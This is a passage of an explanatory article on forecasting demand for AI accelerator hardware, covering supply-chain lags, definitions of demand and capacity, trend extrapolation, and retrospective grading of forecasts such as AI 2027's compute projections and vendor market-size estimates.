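# Forecasting demand for AI compute hardware: scenario methods, sensitivity analysis and their track record

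## What an AI hardware forecast measures

An AI hardware forecast estimates how much computing equipment for artificial intelligence the world will want, buy or run by some future date. Most of that equipment is built around accelerators, chips designed for the large amounts of arithmetic that AI models need. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) are the best known. Chipmakers, banks, research groups, power companies and governments all publish such forecasts. The forecasts differ considerably, partly because they use different methods and partly because they count different things.

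Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. Its suppliers had started work on most of those products months earlier, in factories planned years earlier.

### From wafer to data centre

An accelerator starts as part of a silicon wafer, a disc 12 inches across, in a chip factory or "fab". Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) dominates this step. In *AI Chip Components*, a dataset on accelerator parts, the research group Epoch AI assumes that TSMC has about 90% of the most advanced capacity. Each wafer yields dozens of dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Three other firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked chips that sit beside the die and feed it data quickly. Advanced packaging then joins die and memory into one unit. Nearly all high-end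 accelerators use TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS. Server makers mount the finished packages in racks, which go into a data centre, where they need electricity, cooling and network cables to run.

Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes a wafer about 10 weeks before the accelerator is sold (plausible range 8 to 14) and that packaging starts about 8 weeks before the sale (6 to 10). Memory has to be on hand when packaging starts, so its lag is also about 8 weeks and may reach 16. In a separate analysis of supply constraints, Epoch AI puts die production roughly 16 weeks before shipment. The two figures probably differ because the 10-week lag is counted from when the wafer is finished. With either figure, a chip sold in April used factory capacity in the winter.

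Those delays assume spare capacity at every stage. Lead times grow during shortages, and Nvidia reported in its filing for the quarter to April 2026 that it had at times faced lead times of more than 12 months. Adding capacity takes longer still. Clode (2026), a fund manager who invests in chip companies, writes in the essay *Guardians of the AI galaxy* that a new fab takes about three years. TSMC hopes to be faster. In *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*, Liu reported in October 2026 that the company would build another plant in Tainan, Taiwan, and start production in the first half of 2028.

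Data centres are slow to build too. In its filing for the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia described finding land, power and buildings as a "complex, multi-year process". In August 2026 it agreed to guarantee part of the lease and power payments on a campus in Ohio with room for about 4.25 gigawatts of computers. The first of the campus's nine data centres should open in Nvidia's fiscal year 2029, which begins in early 2028.

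People forecast demand for AI hardware because somebody has to commit money before buyers know what they will want. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers stood at $95.2 billion in January 2026, according to its *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*. They reached $119 billion by April and $279 billion by July. In November, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) put them at $390 billion. Nvidia cannot cancel some of its purchase orders. If its forecast is too low, it loses sales to competitors, and if it is too high, it has to cut prices or write off stock.

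The delays also make forecasting next quarter a different kind of exercise from forecasting 2029. Most of next quarter's chips already exist in some form, so a forecaster with good contacts can roughly count them. The chips of 2029 depend partly on fabs and power lines that nobody has approved yet.

### Demand, orders, shipments, revenue and installed capacity

Demand for AI chips is the quantity buyers would take at the going price if sellers had enough, but forecasts of "AI chip demand" often predict something else. In a shortage, sales can understate demand. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in June 2026 that customers wanted more than the company could supply (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). SemiAnalysis similarly writes in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres, would spend even more if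 they could get the silicon.

Orders are commitments to buy, and one order can cover years. Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, would deploy 2 million more of its GPUs. According to the transcript in Statementdog's *輝達 (NVDA) 2027 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, the deployment runs from that quarter to the second quarter of fiscal 2029. That averages 250,000 GPUs a quarter over eight quarters.

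Shipments are the chips that leave the seller in a given period. They can lag well behind production. Nvidia (2026) reported that its inventories, which include raw materials and unfinished chips as well as finished ones, grew from $21.4 billion to $31.6 billion between January and July 2026. Revenue is shipments multiplied by price, plus income from anything else the company sells. Installed capacity is the total equipment in place, powered and working at a given time, whereas demand, orders, shipments and revenue are amounts per quarter or per year.

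An invented chipmaker with a single product shows how far these can drift apart in one year.

| Quantity | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 100,000 chips | 160,000 chips | +60% | Buyers found more uses for AI |
| New orders | 120,000 chips | 90,000 chips | −25% | Large buyers had signed two-year contracts in year 1 |
| Shipments | 80,000 chips | 100,000 chips | +25% | Packaging capacity grew only this much |
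| Revenue | $2.4 billion | $3.6 billion | +50% | The price rose from $30,000 to $36,000 |
| Installed at year end | 200,000 chips | 220,000 chips | +10% | 60,000 new chips waited for power, and owners retired 20,000 old ones |

An analyst who had predicted 25% growth in "the AI chip market" would be exactly right about shipments, much too low on demand and revenue, and much too high on installed capacity. The analyst would also be wrong about orders, which fell.

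### Chips, dollars, computing capacity and gigawatts

Even chip counts are ambiguous, because people disagree on what counts as one chip. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs. Epoch AI explains in the notes to its chip-sales dataset that Huang was counting dies. Each Blackwell package holds two dies, so counting by package, as is usual, gives 3 million. Epoch AI's own estimate, based on revenue, was 2.54 million, about 15% lower, and the group could not fully explain the difference.

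Companies report dollars more reliably than chips, so many forecasters start from dollars and divide by a price, which is usually a guess. For the previous generation, Hopper, Nvidia's Jensen Huang gave round figures of 4 million GPUs and $100 billion outside China, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI estimates from Nvidia's accounts that Hopper revenue was closer to $126 billion. That would mean 5 million chips at $25,000 each but 4.2 million at $30,000, a difference of 800,000 chips.

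Dollar figures also depend on which equipment they include. Computing products make up only 80–85% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which also includes networking equipment. In one cost breakdown that Epoch AI cites, a complete server with eight H100s, the main Hopper chip, costs about 38% more than the eight GPUs alone. A forecast of spending on AI servers can therefore be well above a forecast of spending on AI chips even if the two forecasters agree.

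Measuring computing capacity in calculations per second lets a forecaster add up chips of different strengths, but it ignores everything except calculation speed. For example, Nvidia's H200 differs from the H100 mainly in having 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. Epoch AI estimates that the extra memory probably adds around $4,000 to the price. For many tasks it is the only reason to buy the newer chip, but a total in calculations per second would barely reflect it.

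Gigawatts measure the electricity that the equipment draws, which is what a utility needs to know. The computing capacity per gigawatt rises as chips improve. If a new accelerator does twice as much work per watt as an old one, a gigawatt of new data centre holds twice the computing capacity. The figure also depends on whether it covers only the computers (the "IT load", as with the 4.25 gigawatts in Ohio) or the cooling and other overheads as well.

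Fiscal calendars also cause errors. Nvidia's fiscal year 2027 ends in January 2027, so its "2027 revenue" is mostly from 2026. The company forecasts $130 billion for its next quarter, 12% more than the previous quarter's revenue. But the next quarter has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Growth per week would be only about 4%.

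### One forecast, taken apart

On 26 August 2026 Nvidia forecast revenue of $108.0 billion, plus or minus 2%, for the quarter ending 25 October, a range of about $105.8 billion to $110.2 billion. This is a complete forecast because it specifies a quantity, a period and a number, and anyone can check it afterwards.

It is also a conditional forecast, one that applies only if a stated condition holds. Nvidia assumed no revenue from sales of data-centre computing products in China. If those sales had resumed, a fair comparison with the forecast would have excluded them. The condition mattered little here, because shipments to China had made up less than 1% of data-centre revenue in the previous quarter. But many longer-range forecasts depend almost entirely on their conditions.

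A scenario describes one possible future under a consistent set of assumptions, often without assigning it a probability. A scenario for the same quarter might have assumed that Beijing lifted its restrictions on buying H200s, which applied even to purchases Washington had licensed, and that Nvidia sold $3 billion of the chips from stock. Revenue in that scenario would be $111 billion. That figure depends on the assumptions, so it is not wrong just because Beijing kept the restrictions. The scenario would be a poor one if its assumptions were inconsistent, for example if Nvidia did not have $3 billion of H200s to sell.

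Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs to see how much its output changes. The baseline, or central case, here is $108 billion in revenue. Suppose that revenue arrives evenly over 13 weeks and that a fault in one component pushes the last week's deliveries into the next quarter. Revenue drops by 108 ÷ 13, or $8.3 billion. If deliveries instead arrive on time but prices are 3% lower, revenue drops by $3.2 billion. With these made-up inputs, the delay reduces revenue by more than twice as much as the price cut, and by almost four times the margin that Nvidia allowed itself. The exercise cannot show how likely either event is.

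Nvidia's actual revenue was $115.8 billion. The outcome ratio is the actual figure divided by the forecast figure:

115.8 ÷ 108.0 = 1.07

A ratio above 1 means that the forecast was too low. Here the result was about 7% above the forecast, well outside the 2% range. That is a sizeable miss for a company forecasting its own sales with a third of the quarter already over. Some of the miss may be deliberate, since investors tend to punish a company that falls short of its guidance and forgive one that beats it. Stock analysts' forecasts had been lower still, with a consensus estimate (the average of their published forecasts) of $105.4 billion before Nvidia gave its guidance, according to S&P Global (2026).

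### Who forecasts, and what they decide

Nvidia and its rivals use forecasts to decide how much wafer, memory and packaging capacity to reserve. TSMC has to decide whether to build that capacity, and it verifies its customers' demand itself. The Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*, described how TSMC checks the cloud companies' capital spending (capex, spending on long-lived assets such as servers and buildings), finances, construction sites and power supply. It had also sent a team to the United States as part of these checks. TSMC said in October 2026 that, after the checks, demand still exceeded supply, and it kept its plan to spend $60–64 billion that year.

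By July 2026, TSMC's forecast of the manufacturing equipment it would need had already risen to 1.9 times its December 2025 level, a senior executive said at an industry event covered by 박 (2026) in *TSMC "AI 수요 30년간 처음"…반도체 장비 수요 1.9배로*. Memory makers face the same decision with a worse history. Clode recalls that the hyperscalers cut their forecasts sharply in 2019, and that Micron lost about $6 billion in 2023 after the industry had overestimated demand based on pandemic sales. Clode expected this history to make suppliers ask for evidence of real demand before they built.

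The hyperscalers forecast their own customers' use of AI to decide how many data centres to start building and how much power to contract for. Utilities then have to judge how many of those data centres will open, because a power station built to supply one still has to be paid for if the data centre is never built. Investors use forecasts to price shares and loans, and governments use them to plan grids and set chip export rules.

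Few of these forecasts are independent of each other. On its August call, Nvidia supported its outlook by citing an expectation that the five largest hyperscalers would spend close to $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. TSMC looks at the same spending plans when it decides how much fab capacity to build, and stock analysts base their estimates partly on what Nvidia and TSMC tell them. When forecasts from a chip designer, a chip manufacturer and a bank agree, they may be based on the same few spending plans.

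## Extending past growth rates

The simplest way to forecast AI hardware is to measure how fast it has been growing and assume that it will carry on at the same rate. The method costs almost nothing, so it also serves as a benchmark for more elaborate forecasts to beat. The forecaster needs a starting amount C₀, a yearly growth factor g and a number of years t:

C(t) = C₀ × gᵗ

To find g, the forecaster usually plots past figures on a logarithmic scale, where steady growth makes a straight line, and fits a line through them. The slope gives the growth factor. Many people quote the same rate as a doubling time, which in months is 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g. Growth of 2.5 times a year means doubling about every nine months.

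For example, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's data-centre computing products brought in $11.3 billion in fiscal 2023, $38.9 billion in fiscal 2024 and $102.3 billion in fiscal 2025. On average, revenue tripled each year (√(102.3 ÷ 11.3) = 3.0), and another year at that rate would have taken fiscal 2026 to about $308 billion. The first three quarters came to $111 billion, so the fourth would have needed $197 billion to meet the forecast, far more than Nvidia's entire revenue even in the quarter to October 2026. Averaging the two years hid a slowdown that had already begun, from 3.4-fold growth in fiscal 2024 to 2.6-fold growth in fiscal 2025.

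An error in the growth rate also gets worse with time. Suppose a forecaster assumes 2.25 times a year and the true figure is 3:

| Years ahead | Growth at 2.25 times a year | Growth at 3 times a year | Actual ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 9 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 11.4 | 27 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 57.7 | 243 | 4.2 |

An error in the starting amount, C₀, matters less than an error in the growth rate because it stays the same in percentage terms. If C₀ is 20% too high, every later figure is also 20% too high.

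Real growth rates are at least this uncertain. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* that the world's AI computing capacity had grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. Forecasts that extend the two ends of this range differ by a factor of 1.5 after one year and a factor of eight after five.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

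In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research during 2027. Its hardware figures come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which measures the world's stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same calculating speed. Dean estimated the stock at 10 million in March 2025 and expected it to reach 100 million by the end of 2027, growing by a factor of about 2.25 a year.

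| Millions of H100-equivalents | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made during the year | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Available at year end | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |

The 2.25 is roughly the product of two smaller rates. Dean assumed that each year chips would do 1.35 times as much work per unit of silicon, and factories would turn 1.65 times as much silicon into AI chips (1.35 × 1.65 = 2.23). Those rates describe new production, but the total stock ends up growing at about the same pace if production keeps growing that fast for several years.

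To forecast chip efficiency, Dean extended a historical trend measured by Epoch AI and checked it against Nvidia's plans. The planned Rubin chip looked likely to be six times as fast as the H100 while using 2.4 times as much silicon. Performance per unit of silicon would therefore grow 2.5 times in three years, or about 1.35 times a year.

The production rate relies more on judgement. Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory had both expanded about 2.5 times in 2024, but TSMC planned to expand packaging by only 1.6 times a year, and SK Hynix projected similar growth in memory demand. Dean guessed that both would beat these figures and double each year, then divided by 1.2 because the products were getting harder to make. The result was about 1.67 times a year, close to the suppliers' own figures.

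Dean then multiplied by a third rate to get the computing capacity of the leading AI company. OpenAI was renting the equivalent of about 460,000 H100s at the end of 2024, roughly 5% of the world total, and Dean expected the leader's share to reach 15–20% by the end of 2027. The share would therefore grow about 1.5 times a year, and the leader's capacity 2.25 × 1.5 = 3.4 times a year. This third rate has less evidence behind it. For 2025 Dean could start from announced budgets, such as Microsoft's $80 billion, but for later years the share depends on Dean's expectation that investors would keep paying for ever larger data centres. Another part of the same document uses 1.4 instead of 1.5, which reduces the leader's growth over three years from 38-fold to 31-fold.

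### How the forecast has done

AI Futures Project graded its own AI 2027 scenario in February 2026, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions concerned compute, and the group found that compute growth was "mostly on pace" while other things were slower. It put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace when it averaged by category, and at 75% when it averaged all the predictions equally, which gave compute more weight.

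The possible exception was the largest training run, the computation that produces a single new model. In Dean's table, the leading company's runs reach 10²⁷ calculations by May 2025 and 4 × 10²⁷ by February 2026. The largest run Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶, half of the May figure and an eighth of the February one. The AI Futures Project's best guess was that nobody had used much more computation than OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. But companies now publish so little about training that the group could not rule out a larger run.

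Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a later and more independent check, estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Dean had forecast 18 million, so the outcome ratio is 1.1, which supports the good grade. But Epoch AI also estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, while in Dean's table it grows only 2.1 times. Tripling to 20 million implies a stock of 6.7 million at the end of 2024, and Dean had 8.5 million. If Epoch AI is right, Dean's starting stock was too high and the growth rate too low, and these two sizeable errors happened to cancel around the date of the grading.

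The 20 million figure also counts sales, and chips take time to install. Epoch AI estimates working capacity at about 16 million if installation takes one quarter and about 12 million if it takes two. The forecast was therefore slightly low compared with sales, slightly high compared with the one-quarter estimate and 50% too high compared with the two-quarter estimate.

Dean's forecast of the leading company's share looks more accurate. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity rose from about 400,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million in 2025, a little over four times. The world total tripled, so OpenAI's share grew by a factor of about 1.4, much as Dean expected. Dean's document gives two figures for the leading company's computing costs in 2025, $12.5 billion and $16 billion. Press reports put OpenAI's costs at $16 billion, which matches the second figure but is well above the first.

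When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again in August 2026, it left out the compute predictions for late 2025 and put overall progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The 2027 forecast cannot be checked yet. To go from 20 million to 100 million in two years, capacity must grow by a factor of 2.24 a year, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that it had grown by a factor of 2.6 in a year. If that rate continues, the total at the end of 2027 will be around 135 million, about a third more than Dean forecast.

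### The "Situational Awareness" scorecards

*Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, extends several past trends. Between 2024 and 2026, it projects that the largest training cluster will grow by a factor of about 3.2 a year, from 100,000 H100-equivalents and 0.1 gigawatts to a million H100-equivalents and 1 gigawatt. Over the same period, it projects that world investment in AI computing will roughly double each year, from $150 billion to $500 billion, and that AI's share of US electricity will rise from 1–2% to 5%.

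Several people have since checked the essay's forecasts and rated the one for investment highest. By June 2025 Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta alone planned to spend about $320 billion that year, against roughly $300 billion on Aschenbrenner's curve, though not all of it was for AI. By May 2026 spending had moved ahead of the curve, and Epoch AI expected AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during the year, about double the essay's figure.

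The forecast for the largest cluster got a worse grade in June 2025, because the biggest training jobs that anyone could verify ran on 100,000 to 150,000 GPUs and the curve implied 300,000. According to Epoch AI, an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, reached 300,000 H100-equivalents that same month. Both findings may be right, because a site can hold far more chips than any one training job uses. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the largest site had 1.5 million by November 2026, more than the million forecast in the essay.

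Aschenbrenner used one growth rate for both chips and electricity, which assumes that chips don't become more efficient, but they did. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of 3.3 times a year. The record for power has doubled only every 10 months, or grown 2.3 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The first gigawatt site still arrived about when he forecast, with New Carlisle reaching roughly 1.1 gigawatts.

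The grade for national electricity use is less reliable. The June 2025 check put AI at 2.3–2.9% of US power, close to the 3% on the curve, but only because it counted capacity under contract or construction as well as capacity in use. A mid-2026 scorecard also rated computing growth "on track", but it relied on the June 2025 check and so adds no independent evidence.

### A survey that guessed too low on revenue

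AI companies pay for hardware partly out of revenue, so a poor revenue forecast can make a hardware forecast wrong. In a 2025 survey, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to predict the combined annualised revenue (the current rate of sales scaled up to a full year) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the organisers, reports that the median forecast was $16 billion and the actual figure was $30.4 billion, 1.9 times the forecast.

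Half of the forecasters expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Even so, many who gave reasons for their forecasts had extended a growth rate of two or three times a year, and actual growth was about 4.8 times.

The starting figure was also too low. The survey gave $4.7 billion, using a number for OpenAI from August 2024, but the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure. Applying that multiple to $6.4 billion gives $21.8 billion, so the outdated starting figure accounts for about half of the miss and the low growth rate for the rest. *AI 2027* did better with a forecast for OpenAI alone, predicting $18 billion when the company reached about $20 billion.

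### "AI and Compute", and the bill for continuing it

The best-known trend of this kind comes from OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018), which reported that the computing used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing about 11.5-fold a year.

Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), replied in 2022 with a paper of nearly the same title. They extended the trend and calculated that by 2026 a single training run would cost as much as the US economy produces in a year. They concluded that the trend had a few years left at most and might already be slowing.

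The paper was right that the 2018 trend would not last. Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of about five a year since 2020. That is around 3,100-fold over five years, compared with more than 200,000-fold at the 2018 rate. But anyone who took the paper as a sign that AI spending was near its ceiling would have been badly wrong, because training costs have kept growing by a factor of 3.5 a year.

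To sustain current trends, spending has to grow by a factor equal to the growth in computing divided by the improvement in computing per dollar. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the industry partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which cannot exceed 100%. In an Epoch AI illustration, two companies that together start with 20% of the total and grow a third faster than the industry have about 80% within five years. After that, the leaders can quadruple their computing each year only if the whole industry does.

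Each year, chips deliver about 1.49 times as much computing per dollar as the year before, so quadrupling total computing power annually would require spending to grow 4 ÷ 1.49 = 2.7 times a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, more than half of today's US GDP. Epoch AI thinks growth like this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up the economy. Such calculations can show that a trend must end, but they are a poor guide to when. Growth can also remain large even if its rate falls by half.

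### When trends break

Growth in AI hardware sales has both sped up and slowed down. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in a year. Since 2024 it has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend at the end of 2022 would have missed the surge, and one who assumed at the end of 2023 that the surge would continue would have overestimated quarterly sales two years later by a factor of almost six.

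Epoch AI's January estimate of 3.3 times a year was an average across this break. The newer figure of 2.5 lies outside that estimate's 90% range. The newer figure is for chips sold and the older one is for total capacity, but the two growth rates would be about equal if growth were steady. Such a range allows for errors in measuring a steady trend, and this trend was not steady.

Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed again since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no revenue from its new Rubin chips by July 2026, then recorded about $20 billion in the following quarter.

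Chip generations are also one reason why two good years are weak evidence about the next five. Computing per dollar hardly improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. Two years may contain just one such change, along with a few very large orders from the same handful of buyers, so eight quarterly figures are probably closer to one or two independent observations.

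Shiller (2026) is more relaxed, arguing in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* that forecasters can extend current trends to 2030 without much doubt because industrial plans take years to change, and that things become "increasingly murky" only afterwards. This is a fair argument for the next year or two, since many of the factories and power contracts already exist, but it is weaker for 2030. The hyperscalers leading the construction already put most of their operating profits into capital spending. Even without physical limits, several more years of the same growth would require much larger profits or a lot of outside funding.

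Dean did not extend the trend that far either. Dean expected a wafer shortage to slow growth in chip production after 2027, from a factor of 1.65 a year to about 1.25. With the same efficiency gains, new computing capacity would grow by a factor of 1.7 a year instead of 2.2. After three years, a forecast that kept the old rate would be too high by a factor of 2.3.

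## Modelling demand from workloads and buyers

A workload model starts with who wants the chips and why, which a trend line doesn't show. The forecaster estimates how much work people will give to AI systems and how much computation that work takes, then divides by how much one chip can do. Each input is a separate claim, so a reader who disagrees with the forecast can identify which number they dispute.

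### From tasks to chips

AI models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For serving, which means running a finished model for its users (also called inference), the formula is:

Chips = (users × tasks per user per day × tokens per task × calculations per token) ÷ (86,400 × chip speed × utilisation)

Chip speed is measured in calculations per second, and a day has 86,400 seconds. Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical output that its owner gets. It is well below 100% because busy chips spend time waiting for data from memory, and companies need enough chips for the busiest hour, so some sit idle at night.

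For training, the formula is:

Chips = (calculations per run × runs × (1 + overhead)) ÷ (seconds available × chip speed × utilisation)

The overhead covers experiments and failed runs. As a rule of thumb, serving a model takes about two calculations per token for each of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and training takes about six.

Here is an invented AI company with one model of 100 billion parameters:

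| Illustrative input | Serving | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 100 million users × 10 tasks a day × 5,000 tokens | One run on 20 trillion tokens, plus twice as much calculation again for experiments |
| Calculations | 10²⁴ a day | 3.6 × 10²⁵ in total |
| Time available | One day | 90 days |
| Chip speed | 10¹⁵ a second | 10¹⁵ a second |
| Utilisation | 25% | 40% |
| Chips needed | 46,000 | 12,000 |

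At $30,000 a chip, the company needs about $1.7 billion of accelerators. If its users start giving the model longer, multi-step agent tasks and the average task grows to 50,000 tokens, serving takes 463,000 chips and the total rises about eightfold, even though the number of users and the size of the model stay the same.

Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026), in *Measured from the feed*, apply the same arithmetic to AI video. They estimate that specialised services will generate 7.16 billion videos in 2026, each taking 125 seconds on one GPU. That is about 249 million GPU-hours. A GPU in use 63% of the time provides about 5,500 hours a year, so generating the videos takes roughly 45,000 GPUs. Training brings the total to 72,600, with a range of 52,200 to 110,000.

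The utilisation figure comes from real services. The average rate of video generation was 62% of the peak rate at OpenAI's Sora and 46% at HeyGen. The number of videos is much less certain. The researchers could measure only about 133 million a year themselves, 2% of the 6.2 billion they found by adding companies' own disclosures. xAI's Grok Imagine accounts for more than half of the 6.2 billion, even after the researchers divided its count by four because it makes about four versions of each video. Every version uses computing time. Counting them all would nearly triple the total, and the estimated serving fleet would grow with it.

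### What the 2023 models left out

In July 2026 the research firm Creative Strategies compared its own and other firms' forecasts from 2023 and 2024 with later results. Its retrospective, *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough* (Bajarin, 2026), includes two demand models from the first half of 2023.

In the first model, from March, an assumed 40 to 60 large-model builds over the next 12 to 24 months add $10–15 billion to the GPU market, or $250 million per build. In the second, from June, sales of AI computing chips grow 31% a year, from about $43 billion in 2023 to $125 billion in 2027. Its forecast for custom chips, which cloud companies design for their own use, is up to 30% of cloud spending on AI chips.

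The June model had expected the whole market to sell $125 billion in all of 2027. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to April 2026 alone was $75.2 billion, or 60% of that. Bajarin points out that the categories differ, because Nvidia's figure includes networking and complete systems. But this doesn't explain the forecast's error, because Nvidia's computing products alone came to about half of the $125 billion in that quarter. Two quarters later, Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion, or 86% of the forecast for the year.

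According to Bajarin, forecasters counted the models that companies would build and the accelerators needed to build them, but missed the market for inference that grew around those accelerators. In terms of the formulas above, the March model included demand from training but not from serving. Bajarin thinks agents were the largest omission because they need so much computing per task.

Companies' adoption of AI supports this explanation, because early forecasts overestimated serious use and underestimated spending. In one survey, technology chiefs had expected nearly universal use by the end of 2024. In a 2024 survey, 52% of respondents had at least one AI application running, but only 10% had one in production at scale. There were fewer serious users than expected, but each used far more computing, so a forecaster who got the number of users right could still have greatly underestimated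 demand for chips.

The other part of the diagnosis, that forecasters treated the equipment around the chip as a minor input, has weaker evidence. A June 2023 forecast put 2027 sales of network switches for AI at $8.5 billion, and 11 months later the forecast had risen 79% to $15.2 billion. Both figures are forecasts, and no actual sales figure for 2027 exists yet. Creative Strategies now expects $105 billion, but for a broader category of networking chips. A July 2024 note put the average rack's power draw at 40 kilowatts by 2030, and Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks already draw 120 to 142 kilowatts. But those are the most powerful racks on sale, and a data centre full of older machines can still have a low average. Bajarin acknowledges this, and also reports large underestimates for packaging and memory.

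The retrospective rightly notes that a newer forecast shows only that expectations have changed, and that only an outcome can prove the old forecast wrong. Yet several of its own headline numbers are only changes in expectations. For example, it reports that the firm's 2027 accelerator forecast is 5.8 times the old figure of $125 billion. That ratio uses a new forecast of $720 billion, but the same article elsewhere gives the forecast as $770 billion.

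Creative Strategies' view of 2030 has also changed quickly. In December 2025, *The Semiconductor Gigacycle* (Bajarin, 2025) gave the consensus forecast for accelerator sales as $300–350 billion by 2029–30. By July 2026, the firm's own model projected $1.36 trillion for 2030, about four times as much. Having just concluded that it was too cautious, the firm may well overcorrect.

### Market-size estimates from AMD, Gartner and IDC

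Chip companies and market researchers publish a simpler kind of demand forecast, the total addressable market (TAM), which is the total that all sellers could sell. The Next Platform's *Ongoing Saga*, a mid-2024 article, collects several of these forecasts. The table below shows them next to the June 2023 model.

| Forecaster | What the figure covers | 2023 | Forecast | Growth over the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
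| Gartner | AI chips in servers, probably without memory | $14 billion | $32.8 billion in 2028 | 2.3 times |
| Wells Fargo | Data-centre GPUs | $37.3 billion | $95.3 billion in 2027 | 2.6 times |
| IDC | All chips in AI systems | $69.1 billion | $193.3 billion in 2027 | 2.8 times |
| June 2023 model | AI computing chips | $43 billion | $125 billion in 2027 | 2.9 times |
| AMD, first estimate | Data-centre accelerators | $30 billion | Over $150 billion in 2027 | 5 times |
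| AMD, December 2023 | Data-centre accelerators | $45 billion | Over $400 billion in 2027 | 9 times |

The estimates for 2023 differ by a factor of five, mostly because they cover different things. Even a single firm's categories can be hard to reconcile. IDC expected AI servers to bring in $49.1 billion in 2027, a quarter of the revenue it expected from chips in AI systems. It did not count machines that run AI on ordinary processors as AI servers, and its chip total included those in equipment outside data centres.

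Gartner's forecast was still too low after allowing for differences in definition. The Next Platform suggested that the AI chip might be half the value of an accelerator and the accelerator half the cost of a system. On that generous reading, Gartner's forecast of $32.8 billion for 2028 implies about $131 billion of complete systems. Nvidia's data-centre business alone had sales equal to 82% of that in the three months to October 2026. Gartner had expected growth to slow from 50% in 2024 to about 12% a year.

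AMD, which competes with Nvidia in GPUs, has repeatedly raised its market estimates while changing what they cover. In June 2025 its chief executive, Lisa Su, estimated the market for accelerators alone at $500 billion. In November the company estimated more than $1 trillion by 2030, but CRN Asia's *AMD sees 'very clear path' to double-digit share* explains that this figure also included CPUs and networking, so the doubling is weak evidence that AMD expected more demand for accelerators. By July 2026, AMD (2026) expected accelerators to grow from about $200 billion in 2025 to $1.4 trillion in 2030, within a total of about $2 trillion that also includes chips for PCs and other devices.

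The server CPU estimates are easier to compare because the product and the target year stay the same. In late 2025 AMD expected that market to grow from $26 billion to about $60 billion in 2030. The forecast had doubled to $120 billion by May 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *The $120 Billion Growth Driver Sitting Inside AMD's AI Juggernaut* (2026), and AMD raised it to $220 billion in July. AMD argued that agents need ordinary processors as well as accelerators. This workload argument is reasonable, but the original forecast can't have had much evidence behind it if it nearly quadrupled within a year.

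AMD's early estimates of the accelerator market were too low. Growth of 50% a year from its first figure gives $68 billion for 2025, and growth of 70% a year from its second gives $130 billion. AMD later put the figure at $200 billion, which gives outcome ratios of 3.0 and 1.5. The early estimates were low even though AMD has an obvious interest in high ones. A bigger market makes its shares more attractive, and a high estimate commits it to nothing, since most of the sales would go to Nvidia. Su recalled listeners objecting that the $500 billion figure seemed too high.

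AMD, the forecaster with the most to gain from a high number, had the smallest error, while the market researchers, who sell no chips, had much larger errors. This is only weak evidence that AMD knew more, because a forecaster who exaggerates looks skilful when a market grows faster than almost anyone expects. The same habit would produce the worst forecast in a downturn.

### Whether cheaper computing lowers demand

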